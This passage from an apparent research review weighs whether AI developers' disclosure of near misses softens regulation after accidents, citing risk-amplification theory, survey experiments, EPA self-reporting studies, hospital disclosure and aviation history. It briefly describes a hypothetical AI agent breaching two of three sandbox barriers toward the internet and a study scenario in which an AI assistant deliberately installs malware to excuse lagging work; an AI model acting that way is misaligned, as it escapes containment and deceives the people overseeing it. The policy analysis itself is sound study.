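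Heavy coverage can amplify a risk regardless of its content. Repeated stories bring earlier failures to mind, as in Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades. Even balanced coverage may leave people more worried, and Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Disputes among experts have a similar effect because they give the impression that nobody knows the facts. Dramatic details also amplify a risk. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.

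Regular incident reports give journalists more to write about, and experts will argue over what vague reports mean. By this reasoning, frequent disclosure could make a technology seem more dangerous even if every report was accurate and every incident minor.

Attempts to reassure people can also go wrong. Kasperson and colleagues' list of events that might alarm the public includes a statement by regulators that the risk from a contaminant in the water is very low compared with other risks. People may take this to mean that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed. A developer that responded to each near miss by comparing its risk with that of car accidents might make the same mistake.

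Disclosing a problem can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. After Switzerland found bacterial contamination in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, it recalled 200 tons and ordered them incinerated. French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25 percent. An AI developer that reveals a failure may likewise hurt its competitors somewhat, which gives them a reason to discourage it from doing so again.

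Amplified fear can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

But the same process can make a risk seem smaller. When Kasperson and colleagues were writing, the public took little interest in indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, though all three were serious and well-documented risks. Prolonged disclosure might make AI failures seem less serious too, and lead to underreaction.

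The theory cannot predict which of these will happen. It was introduced as a "fledgling conceptual framework" that might or might not ever predict how the public responds to a particular risk. It is more useful for explaining how publicity could defeat the purpose of disclosure than for estimating how often it does.

### Admissions as evidence

Disclosures also give a company's opponents something to quote. In 1973 Ford sent the American road safety agency an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The analysis compared the cost of preventing the leaks with the value of the lives saved, using the agency's own figure of about $200,000 per life. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published it as evidence that Ford had knowingly sold the Pinto, a small car, with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The analysis wasn't about rear-end collisions, but it became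 the best-known evidence that Ford had put a price on its customers' lives.

An accusation that a company knew about a risk is more damaging than one of carelessness, and a published risk assessment proves that the company knew. A company that publicly warned of the risk can reply that its customers and the government knew too. That reply is stronger if the company also did something about the risk. If it released the system unchanged, the warning mainly helps its accusers.

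Opponents sometimes use disclosures to get a sensible law passed. A 2000 law required disclosure of how likely cars were to roll over, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) says this helped lead to minimum rollover standards in 2005. Disclosure contributed to more regulation, but that alone doesn't make the standards an overreaction.

### What people make of silence

A developer might say nothing to avoid these risks, but economists have a well-known argument that this should fail. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of it in 1981, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* mentions a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator as one case.

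Imagine five AI developers that had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 near misses last year. The regulator knows these figures but not which belongs to whom. If all five stay silent, the regulator can only assume that each had the average of 20. The developers with 0 and 10 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent three is now 30, so the developer with 20 has a reason to publish as well. That leaves two, with an average of 35, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and everyone can work out that it had 40.

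Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, there would be little need to compel disclosure, because silence would be as damaging as the worst possible news. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence and found that unravelling often does not happen. The argument's assumptions suggest several reasons.

Milgrom assumes that the company can withhold information but cannot misreport it, that disclosure carries no expense or risk, and that the regulator can tell when the company is withholding something. None of these assumptions is safe for AI developers. Outsiders can rarely check a count of near misses, and publishing one may invite lawsuits or show attackers where to look. A regulator also may not know whether a silent company is hiding near misses or never looked for any.

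The unravelling can stop simply because some developers don't know their own figures. Suppose there are ten developers, two each with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 near misses, and one of each pair keeps no records. The record-keepers with 0, 10 and 20 publish. The other seven stay silent, and their average is about 24. Outsiders can judge the silent developers only by that average, so the record-keepers with 30 and 40 look better than they are and have no reason to publish. If regulators required every developer to keep records, those two could no longer pass for developers that don't know their figures.

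People may not be suspicious enough when a developer stays silent. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players tended to share good news and withhold bad news, but many of those receiving the information underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets very little such feedback about serious AI accidents, because there have been few of them. Silence may therefore work well for a developer until the first bad accident, when people realize they had underestimated the danger. Their estimate then rises further than it would have if they had known more beforehand, which is one of the better reasons to think that earlier disclosure would soften the response.

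A good company may also prefer silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene scores, while those rated somewhat lower disclosed theirs to stand out. The post mainly argues that silence can be safest when a company does not know what its audience wants. This applies especially to near misses, because one regulator might see a long list of them as evidence of careful monitoring and another as evidence of a dangerous product.

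Unravelling also depends on a reward for the company that discloses. Customers can reward a safe developer by buying from it, but legislators usually write one law for a whole industry. A developer with an excellent record could publish all of it and still face strict rules after a competitor's accident, unless the law treated companies with better records differently.

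## Experiments on disclosure, blame and support for regulation

The most direct test of the claim would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would have several thousand people read about the same AI accident, tell a random half that the company had published its earlier near misses, and ask everyone what the government should do. A clear difference between the two groups' answers would almost certainly be due to the disclosure, because people were assigned to the groups at random.

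Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether transparency by AI developers prevents overreaction in regulation after an incident. Researchers have tested parts of this question separately, often in other industries, and several have measured how news of an AI failure affects people's opinions.

### Voluntary action and the demand for laws

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University came closest to testing whether companies' conduct changes how much regulation people want. In their experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voters, environmental activists and government officials read about voluntary programmes in which companies agreed to reduce some environmental harm. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on much stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

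That condition works against a developer that is open while its competitors are not. It is less of a problem for the industry as a whole, because there are few frontier developers and they could plausibly all take part. A law such as SB 53 could also make them take part, but people might then credit the law and ask for more laws like it.

The companies in the environmental programmes promised to do less harm, whereas a developer that publishes a near miss only admits that it happened. The experiments also did not involve a recent incident, so they cannot show whether such promises would still convince people shortly after a disaster.

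Few other researchers have looked at the question. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article, calls the Stanford work a notable exception in a field that had mostly ignored how companies' behaviour affects what voters want.

An experiment about AI also suggests that people respond to concrete measures. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked nearly 1,200 AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Adding safeguards to the scenario raised the public's average support for the project from -0.70 to 0.25 on a scale from -2 to 2. The change is large, but the question was about support for a project rather than for regulation, and the scenario treated the safeguards as real.

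### Revealing a crisis first

Public relations researchers have tested whether it helps a company to disclose its own bad news before others do. They call this "stealing thunder", a tactic trial lawyers sometimes use when they mention the weakest part of their case before the other side can. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen compared a company that announced its own crisis with one that waited and answered journalists' questions. Participants found the company that announced its crisis more credible, and those who found it more credible tended to see the crisis as less severe.

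The effect on perceived severity matters most for regulation, because people who think an accident was minor have less reason to want a new law. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that participants thought the crisis just as serious whether or not the company revealed it first. Revealing it first still helped the company, mainly with people who were already attached to the brand.

Lee also found that the strategy worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. AI developers may find this condition hard to meet. Anthropic, for example, has publicly said what it hopes transparency will achieve.

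An-Sofie Claeys and colleagues came closer to testing whether disclosure makes an accident less surprising. In *Is old news no news?* (2016), they found that people paid less attention to bad publicity about a company when the company had already revealed the problem itself. If this also happens with AI incidents, news stories that follow a developer's own disclosure would cause less alarm, perhaps even when alarm was warranted.

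In all these experiments, the company discloses the same crisis that others are about to report. The claim about AI is that disclosing near misses will soften the response to a different, more serious event months later. The experiments also usually measure the company's credibility and sales rather than support for regulation, and someone can keep using a chatbot while wanting the government to regulate it.

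*The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, a doctoral dissertation by Choi (2024), compared denial, excuse and apology as company responses to an AI failure. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, denial worked worst, and the difference between an excuse and an apology was not significant. Choi took this to mean that acknowledging the problem is what counts, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

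The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas (2025) says in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people put more blame on companies that overstated what their AI could do. This is a reason for disclosing weaknesses before an incident, since a developer that had done so would be harder to accuse of overstatement.

### Trust without acceptance

People who trust a company may still reject its product. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues measured trust and acceptance separately in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague reassurance about a vaccine or specific information that was favourable or unfavourable.

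People who read the unfavourable facts were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

A survey reported in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* fits this pattern. Almost 35 percent of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccines said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of that group felt that key information was missing. People are not always good at explaining their own attitudes, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

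If Petersen's result holds for AI, a candid developer would gain credibility but its technology would lose support. Candour may still be worthwhile, because officials writing rules after an accident are more likely to listen to a developer they believe. But the result does not suggest that candour will make the public want fewer rules.

Many experiments on AI and disclosure test the effect of telling people that AI helped to produce a piece of work, rather than disclosure by AI developers. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers of news articles reported less trust and bought fewer subscriptions after a detailed statement of how journalists had used AI, but a single line had no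 such effect. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

An incident report has to be detailed to be useful to engineers. If readers react to it as they did to the news articles, they will ask for the full report but trust the company less for having written it, though their lower trust might be warranted.

### What a near miss seems to mean

Companies that disclose a problem usually also describe the precautions they have taken since. In two experiments reported in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz had participants read about the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Some also read about precautions that authorities might take in case the fields were harmful. Although authorities would have meant these precautions to reassure people, reading about them made participants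 more worried and did not increase their trust.

The participants' reasoning is understandable. Most people cannot judge the physics for themselves, so they may suspect that authorities who move masts away from schools know of a danger. A developer that announces five new safeguards after a near miss could raise the same suspicion.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that near misses can also make people less careful. Participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly. In another task, they decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that it had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk, although it had survived by luck.

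Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the description of a near miss affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people made decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deepwater drilling. After a near miss, they took more risks if it looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if it looked like one that almost happened.

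Suppose an AI agent gets past two of the three barriers around a test environment before the third stops it. The developer could accurately write that its safeguards kept the agent from reaching the internet, and a critic could just as accurately write that the agent broke through most of the defences before the last one stopped it. The developer's account would probably reassure readers and the critic's would probably alarm them, so who writes the summary may matter more than how many near misses a company publishes.

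A company that wants light regulation has a reason to prefer the first description. A report would be most useful to regulators if it covered how many barriers failed, how likely the last one was to hold, and what would have happened if it hadn't. However, Tinsley and her colleagues measured people's own decisions about risk, not their support for regulation, and someone who would evacuate before a hurricane does not necessarily want a stricter building code.

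### News of AI failures

The best evidence on how AI misuse affects support for regulation comes from an experiment on American election campaigns. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups of just under 500. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for example with fake videos. Two others read about more ordinary uses, such as improving a campaign's operations or its outreach to voters, and the last group read nothing.

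All participants then said whether they agreed that powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of those who had read nothing, 29 percent agreed, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

After reading a few sentences about politicians' deceptive use of AI, people's support for a ban on all powerful AI rose by nearly a third. By the scope test, such a ban would be a clear overreaction to some politicians making fake videos. These readers also became more supportive of stricter oversight of AI in elections, which fits the cause much better.

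In a second experiment, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people punished politicians for using AI deceptively. The 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents who took part read about deceptive uses by one party or the other, or read nothing. The guilty party did not fall meaningfully in any group's opinion. Democrats, however, became more likely to support halting AI, whichever party was guilty, which suggests that blame shifted from the people who misused AI to AI itself.

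Other experiments find that blame also spreads from one AI system to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed the normal procedure. Participants rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave badly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

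When the chatbot had misbehaved, the average rating for chatbots in general rose from 2.74 to 3.93. The equivalent rise for human assistants was from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. But when Manoli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, and asked about all AIs or all humans, only the AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of its whole group. Their article also describes 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In these, one AI's failure also lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than one person's failure lowered their opinion of other people.

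These results support Sean McGregor's worry that people will blame responsible companies for harm done by careless ones. However, Manoli and colleagues' participants knew nothing about who had built the AI. A useful next experiment would test whether the damage spreads as far when people can compare two developers' safety records.

Most of this research predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the consultancy Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and in August. The script for the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in for the second round, and participants who might have dismissed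 catastrophic risk as fearmongering took it seriously. Many were horrified and brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in before, even though OpenAI had published its own account of it. They learned about the break-in from a script designed to win support for safety rules.

The incident may have changed opinions about risk more than opinions about policy. In the first round, people already supported all six proposed measures, including compulsory incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story of the break-in may not explain the whole difference.

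National polls are consistent with a modest effect. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. The summer's incidents may have contributed to the increase, but so may worries about jobs and data centres.

Support for regulation was already high in December 2025, when Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but only by about 3 points, and Brazilians slightly preferred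 self-regulation.

Two of their other results fit poorly with the claim, because they give no sign that a better-informed or more trusting public would want fewer rules. People who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, and people who trusted technology companies were no less likely to support it. These are correlations, so they do not show what would happen if a company taught people about AI or earned their trust.

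Good news about AI seems to reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment, and those who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation. A developer that only wanted lighter rules might do better to advertise its product's benefits than to publish its near misses.

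People may learn most from disclosures about failures they cannot see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents, such as a chatbot that recommends putting down a dog because it has diarrhoea. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin with the developer, such as how it collected its data. People are probably often unaware of near misses inside a company too.

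Support for drastic policies also depends on which alternatives people are offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 57 percent of voters would ban local data centres. When the poll offered safety standards as an alternative, support for a ban fell to 38 percent. Only 6 percent wanted data centres with no AI rules. The people who told Jungherr and colleagues that they wanted to stop AI might also have accepted a narrower policy.

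This suggests that openness could help without changing public opinion much. If earlier near misses have already led experts to draft a workable rule, legislators can propose it instead of a ban. But voters would probably want that rule to be binding. In the same poll, 65 percent preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review.

The missing experiment on disclosure would have to be larger than most of these. If an AI accident raised support for a ban from 29 to 38 percent, as news of deception did, and earlier disclosure halved the increase, support would reach 33.5 percent. A study with 500 people in each group would detect the 4.5-point difference only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would require about 1,800 people in each group.

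### Why a survey is not a legislature

Even a large experiment would mostly measure what ordinary people say they want. Unlike someone who ticks a box to stop AI, legislators have to define which AI systems count as powerful, pay for enforcement and face the companies' lobbyists. They may also have an old bill ready or an election to win. The Stanford researchers included government officials, which makes their result more useful than most, but the officials were answering a questionnaire and had no angry constituents to deal with.

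Typical survey experiments also cover too short a period. Participants read a text and answer questions within a few minutes. For transparency to prevent overreaction, its effect would have to last from the disclosure until the accident, which could be years, and then through the months it takes to pass a law. Researchers could contact the same people again after six months, but most of them may well have forgotten the disclosure.

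A survey also gives a company's disclosure far more attention than it would get in real life. The disclosure might make up half of what a participant reads, whereas after a fatal accident it would be a paragraph near the end of a news story, alongside pictures of the victims and interviews with their families. Jungherr and colleagues note that their short texts probably understate the effect of repeated and emotional coverage. A similar experiment on disclosure would therefore probably underestimate the effect of the accident and overestimate the effect of the disclosure.

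## Statistical studies of firms that report their own failures

Official records show what regulators did, which is better evidence than surveys of what people said they wanted. Since the 1990s, the American government has invited companies to report their own violations and reduce their pollution, and economists have studied whether officials then treated those companies more leniently. They often did, although the leniency was for individual companies and the reasons for it are not always clear.

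### Lighter enforcement for polluters

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, a safe harbour for companies that report their own failures. The EPA would reduce or waive the fine if a company found a violation through its own checks, reported it promptly and corrected it. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had only filled in forms badly, while others had shipped hazardous waste illegally.

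*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported themselves. Those companies also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved.

An earlier draft by Toffel and Short (2008) compared 688 facilities that had reported a violation with about 19,300 that had not. Each self-reporter's comparison group came from the same industry and had an identical record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. Over a follow-up period of up to five years, self-reporters had 17 percent fewer air pollution inspections than expected from their comparison groups. They also had 20 percent fewer releases of toxic chemicals from unusual events such as ruptured tanks, or about one fewer every three years.

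Facilities with clean records accounted for these results. After reporting their own violations, they had 23 percent fewer inspections and 23 percent lower toxic releases. The draft found no clear drop in either among facilities with recent violations.

The EPA had never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a report meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. In practice, regulators seem to have interpreted a report based on what they already thought of the company, much as people did in the surveys on trust in nuclear power and food.

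The data on toxic releases are especially useful because facilities had to report their releases whether or not anyone inspected. If the study had relied only on violations that inspectors found, self-reporters might have looked cleaner only because inspectors visited them less often.

However, the claim about AI concerns what happens after serious harm, and the Audit Policy offered no leniency for violations that had caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent and substantial danger.

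The EPA's 33/50 programme rewarded a different kind of cooperation. In 1991 the agency began asking companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement.

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared participants in a voluntary pollution-reduction program with non-participants, using data from 1989 to 1995 on 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 facilities. It estimates that by 1995, joining had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent.

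The raw figures show a smaller difference. In an average year before the programme, regulators took enforcement action against 5.2 percent of participants' facilities, compared with 7.5 percent once it was running. For non-participants, the share rose from 6.1 to 10.6 percent. The increase was smaller for participants, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The larger estimates come from models that adjust for other differences between the groups, such as the size of the firms.

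It is also doubtful that the EPA was rewarding openness. Federal law already required all these firms to report their toxic releases, so participants and non-participants had disclosed the same kind of information. Participants added a plan to pollute less. The study is therefore better evidence that regulators reward a promise to improve than that they reward openness.

Economists disagree about whether companies kept the promise. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, mostly in its first year. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation was not associated with the fall in emissions. If they are right, regulators underreacted by relaxing their scrutiny of companies that had done nothing special to earn it.

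### Hospitals that admit mistakes

A hospital that admits an error gives the patient evidence for a lawsuit, so hospital lawyers have traditionally advised doctors to say little. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation when it was at fault.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared a health system's claims and costs before and after the program began, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The health system's total liability costs fell by more than half.

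The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. The Hospitalist describes a comparison with 20 insurers of physicians, which suggests that Michigan did better than its peers on legal costs and speed of settlement. Kachalia and colleagues, quoted in HealthLeaders, concluded only that a hospital can adopt such a programme without increasing its liability claims and costs.

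Kachalia, Michelle Mello and others later studied a similar programme at four Massachusetts hospitals, this time comparing them with hospitals that had none. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018) reports that the trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none. In a separate study of the same programme from 2013 to 2015, only about 5 percent of the events it handled led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. These results are less impressive than Michigan's but probably more reliable, and they still suggest that hospitals' fear of admitting mistakes was exaggerated.

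But these hospitals offered compensation as well as disclosing their errors, so neither study can isolate the effect of disclosure. The hospitals also notified the person they had harmed, who could accept an apology and a payment and decide not to sue. An AI developer that publishes a near miss has nobody to settle with. If a different failure kills people a year later, the victims' families may never have read the earlier report, and compensating them would not stop legislators from passing a law.

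### Why poor performers join

The chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, and one of the guiding principles was to tell officials and the public promptly about chemical hazards. Each company assessed its own progress, and when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

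King and Lenox used data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program released more toxic chemicals than other firms of similar size in the same line of business, and they did not improve any faster. In some models, members appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference disappeared when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms.

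The whole industry cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than they had before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to companies that had not joined.

This may be partly because members measured and reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The same problem could affect any comparison of AI developers, since the company that looks hardest for near misses will usually find the most.

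Still, it makes sense that a programme without penalties would attract poor performers. Membership works like insurance, because after an accident a company can point to it as proof that it took safety seriously. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year and would save a company $40 million in reputational damage after an accident. The protection is worth $800,000 a year to a safe company with a 2 percent annual chance of an accident, which would stay out, and $4 million a year to a dangerous one with a 10 percent chance, which would join.

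Economists call this adverse selection. Companies that have joined may also make less effort, because outsiders find it harder to tell them from the industry's best. King and Lenox compare this effect to a smoke screen.

If independent auditors expelled unsafe members, and the dangerous company would have to spend $5 million a year to pass their audits, it would no longer join just for the protection. Membership would then be a sign of safety, so the safe company might find it worth the fee.

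Toffel and Short argue that a signal is informative only if faking it would do bad companies more harm than good. This may be why the Audit Policy did better than Responsible Care. Admitting a violation to a regulator that can inspect the whole plant is risky for a company with more to hide, while signing a list of principles is not. Even so, some companies with poor records did report themselves.

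In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The more successful ones often also have third parties check compliance. By this standard, a voluntary pledge by every frontier developer to publish its safety policies would reveal little about which developers were safe. A pledge to let outsiders examine incident logs, with consequences for omissions, would reveal more.

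### From one company to a whole industry

All these studies measure how officials or patients treated one organisation at a time, while the claim about AI concerns laws for a whole industry. An inspector can visit a cooperative factory less often than a suspicious one, but a legislature would have to write that difference into the law, for example by waiving some other requirement for developers that report their near misses.

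Part of the leniency also came from shifting inspections to other companies. Suppose inspectors visit each of 100 factories once a year, and 20 start reporting their own violations. If inspectors visit those 20 factories 17 percent less often, they have about three visits a year to spare for the other 80. This is a sensible use of their time, but the total amount of regulation has not changed. If all 100 factories reported themselves, inspectors would have no group of less cooperative factories to visit instead, and the advantage of reporting might disappear.

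When regulators are lenient towards one company, only that company benefits, whereas a milder law benefits the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry instead of on individual firms. Suppose one of five AI developers could spend $10 million on disclosure and save the industry $40 million in badly designed rules. An equal share of the saving would be $8 million, so that developer would lose money by being open, though the five together would gain. Each would therefore prefer that another developer paid for disclosure.

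The routine enforcement decisions in these studies also differ from lawmaking after a disaster. Few people notice when an inspector skips a visit to a well-run plant, and the inspector can resume visits the next year. Enforcement records from ordinary years reflect little of the political pressure that legislators face after a disaster.

Firm-level studies support an early step in the claim that transparency can prevent overreaction. They show that officials sometimes notice when a company discloses a failure, and that they do not automatically punish the company. If regulators had more often inspected companies that reported their own failures, it would be hard to believe that legislators would be more forgiving.

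### Accidents can cause openness

A researcher might instead compare whole industries to see whether the more open ones have more proportionate laws, but the laws may have come before the openness. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, says they have emerged in industries that citizens and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry fits this description, since the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

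In such industries, an accident leads to public distrust and strict rules. Companies then become more open, either because the rules require it or because they want to repair their reputations. A comparison across industries today would find that the open ones face the strictest rules, but this would not show that openness provokes regulation.

The same history could also make openness look more effective than it is. After an industry's first few disasters, legislators may already have passed most of the laws they can think of, so they have little to add after the next accident. A researcher who counted only new laws might attribute this apparent restraint to the industry's openness rather than to the heavy regulation already in place.

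Individual companies show a similar pattern. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, review earlier research and conclude that companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear getting caught. In Innes and Sam's study, 42 percent of firms that joined the 33/50 programme had faced an enforcement action in the previous two years, compared with 10 percent of those that did not.

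Companies that self-report after an unusually bad year would probably face fewer inspections the next year anyway, which makes the effect of self-reporting harder to measure. Toffel and Short address this fairly well by matching self-reporters with companies that had just had an equally bad year. But matching cannot account for changes that don't appear in regulators' records. If a factory hires a better safety manager, she may both report its old violations and prevent new ones, and the factory would have improved even if she had reported nothing.

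### The data a real test would need

A proper test would start with a list of serious accidents in many industries and countries, including those after which legislators did nothing. A researcher who started with a list of famous safety laws would miss most of the mild responses.

For each accident, the researcher would record how open the industry had been over roughly the previous five years, counting public disclosure and notification separately. The researcher would also need exposure data, to avoid mistaking a large industry that reports a lot for a dangerous one, and would record how severe each accident was, how strict the existing rules were, how much people trusted the industry, and whether campaigners had a bill ready.

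The regulatory response would be the hardest part to measure. Experts would have to judge whether each new law was proportionate, because counting the laws would not be enough. Ideally they would not know how open the industry had been, because that might influence their judgement.

Cases in which openness changed for a reason unrelated to accidents would help rule out reverse causation. For example, if a court ruling forced some American states to publish the safety records of every industry, researchers could check whether those states began responding more proportionately to accidents than other states did.

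Statistical studies would need many accidents to show whether openness reduces overreaction. If legislators overreacted to 40 percent of accidents in secretive industries and 25 percent in open ones, a study would need about 150 accidents of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that legislators' responses to different accidents are independent, but many of the same legislators are likely to respond to two plane crashes in the same country.

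None of the studies of polluters and hospitals tests whether openness about failures affects the laws, which is the claim about AI. The closest in design is *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, by Guerrero and Innes, which compares American states instead of individual firms. The states' laws offer different rewards to companies that report their own violations, and the paper measures how those laws affect pollution and enforcement.

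Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* supplies more of the missing evidence, because it compares what Congress did after several kinds of accident and natural disaster. Researchers could add a measure of how much each industry had disclosed beforehand. But they would have to leave out the earthquakes and hurricanes, and the remaining oil spills and nuclear accidents would number far fewer than 300.

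## Aviation and nuclear power: industries that share near misses

Airlines and nuclear operators have shared reports of near misses for more than four decades, long enough to see how governments responded to later accidents. Both industries began sharing them systematically only after a disaster that an earlier near miss had foreshadowed. Disasters thus prompted the sharing, and this reverse causation complicates any comparison between industries. But investigators established in detail who knew what before each accident and what officials did with that knowledge.

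### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew thought this allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the approach, but decided it did not apply to him. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

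The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and had landed safely. United had recently invited its pilots to report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them. The crew reported the mistake and United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never saw the warning.

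United did contact the control tower at Dulles, although this is often told as a story about one company keeping a lesson to itself. The airline came away believing that controllers would in future wait until flights were about 30 miles from the airport before clearing them, and would watch them on radar when time allowed. United also asked several other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

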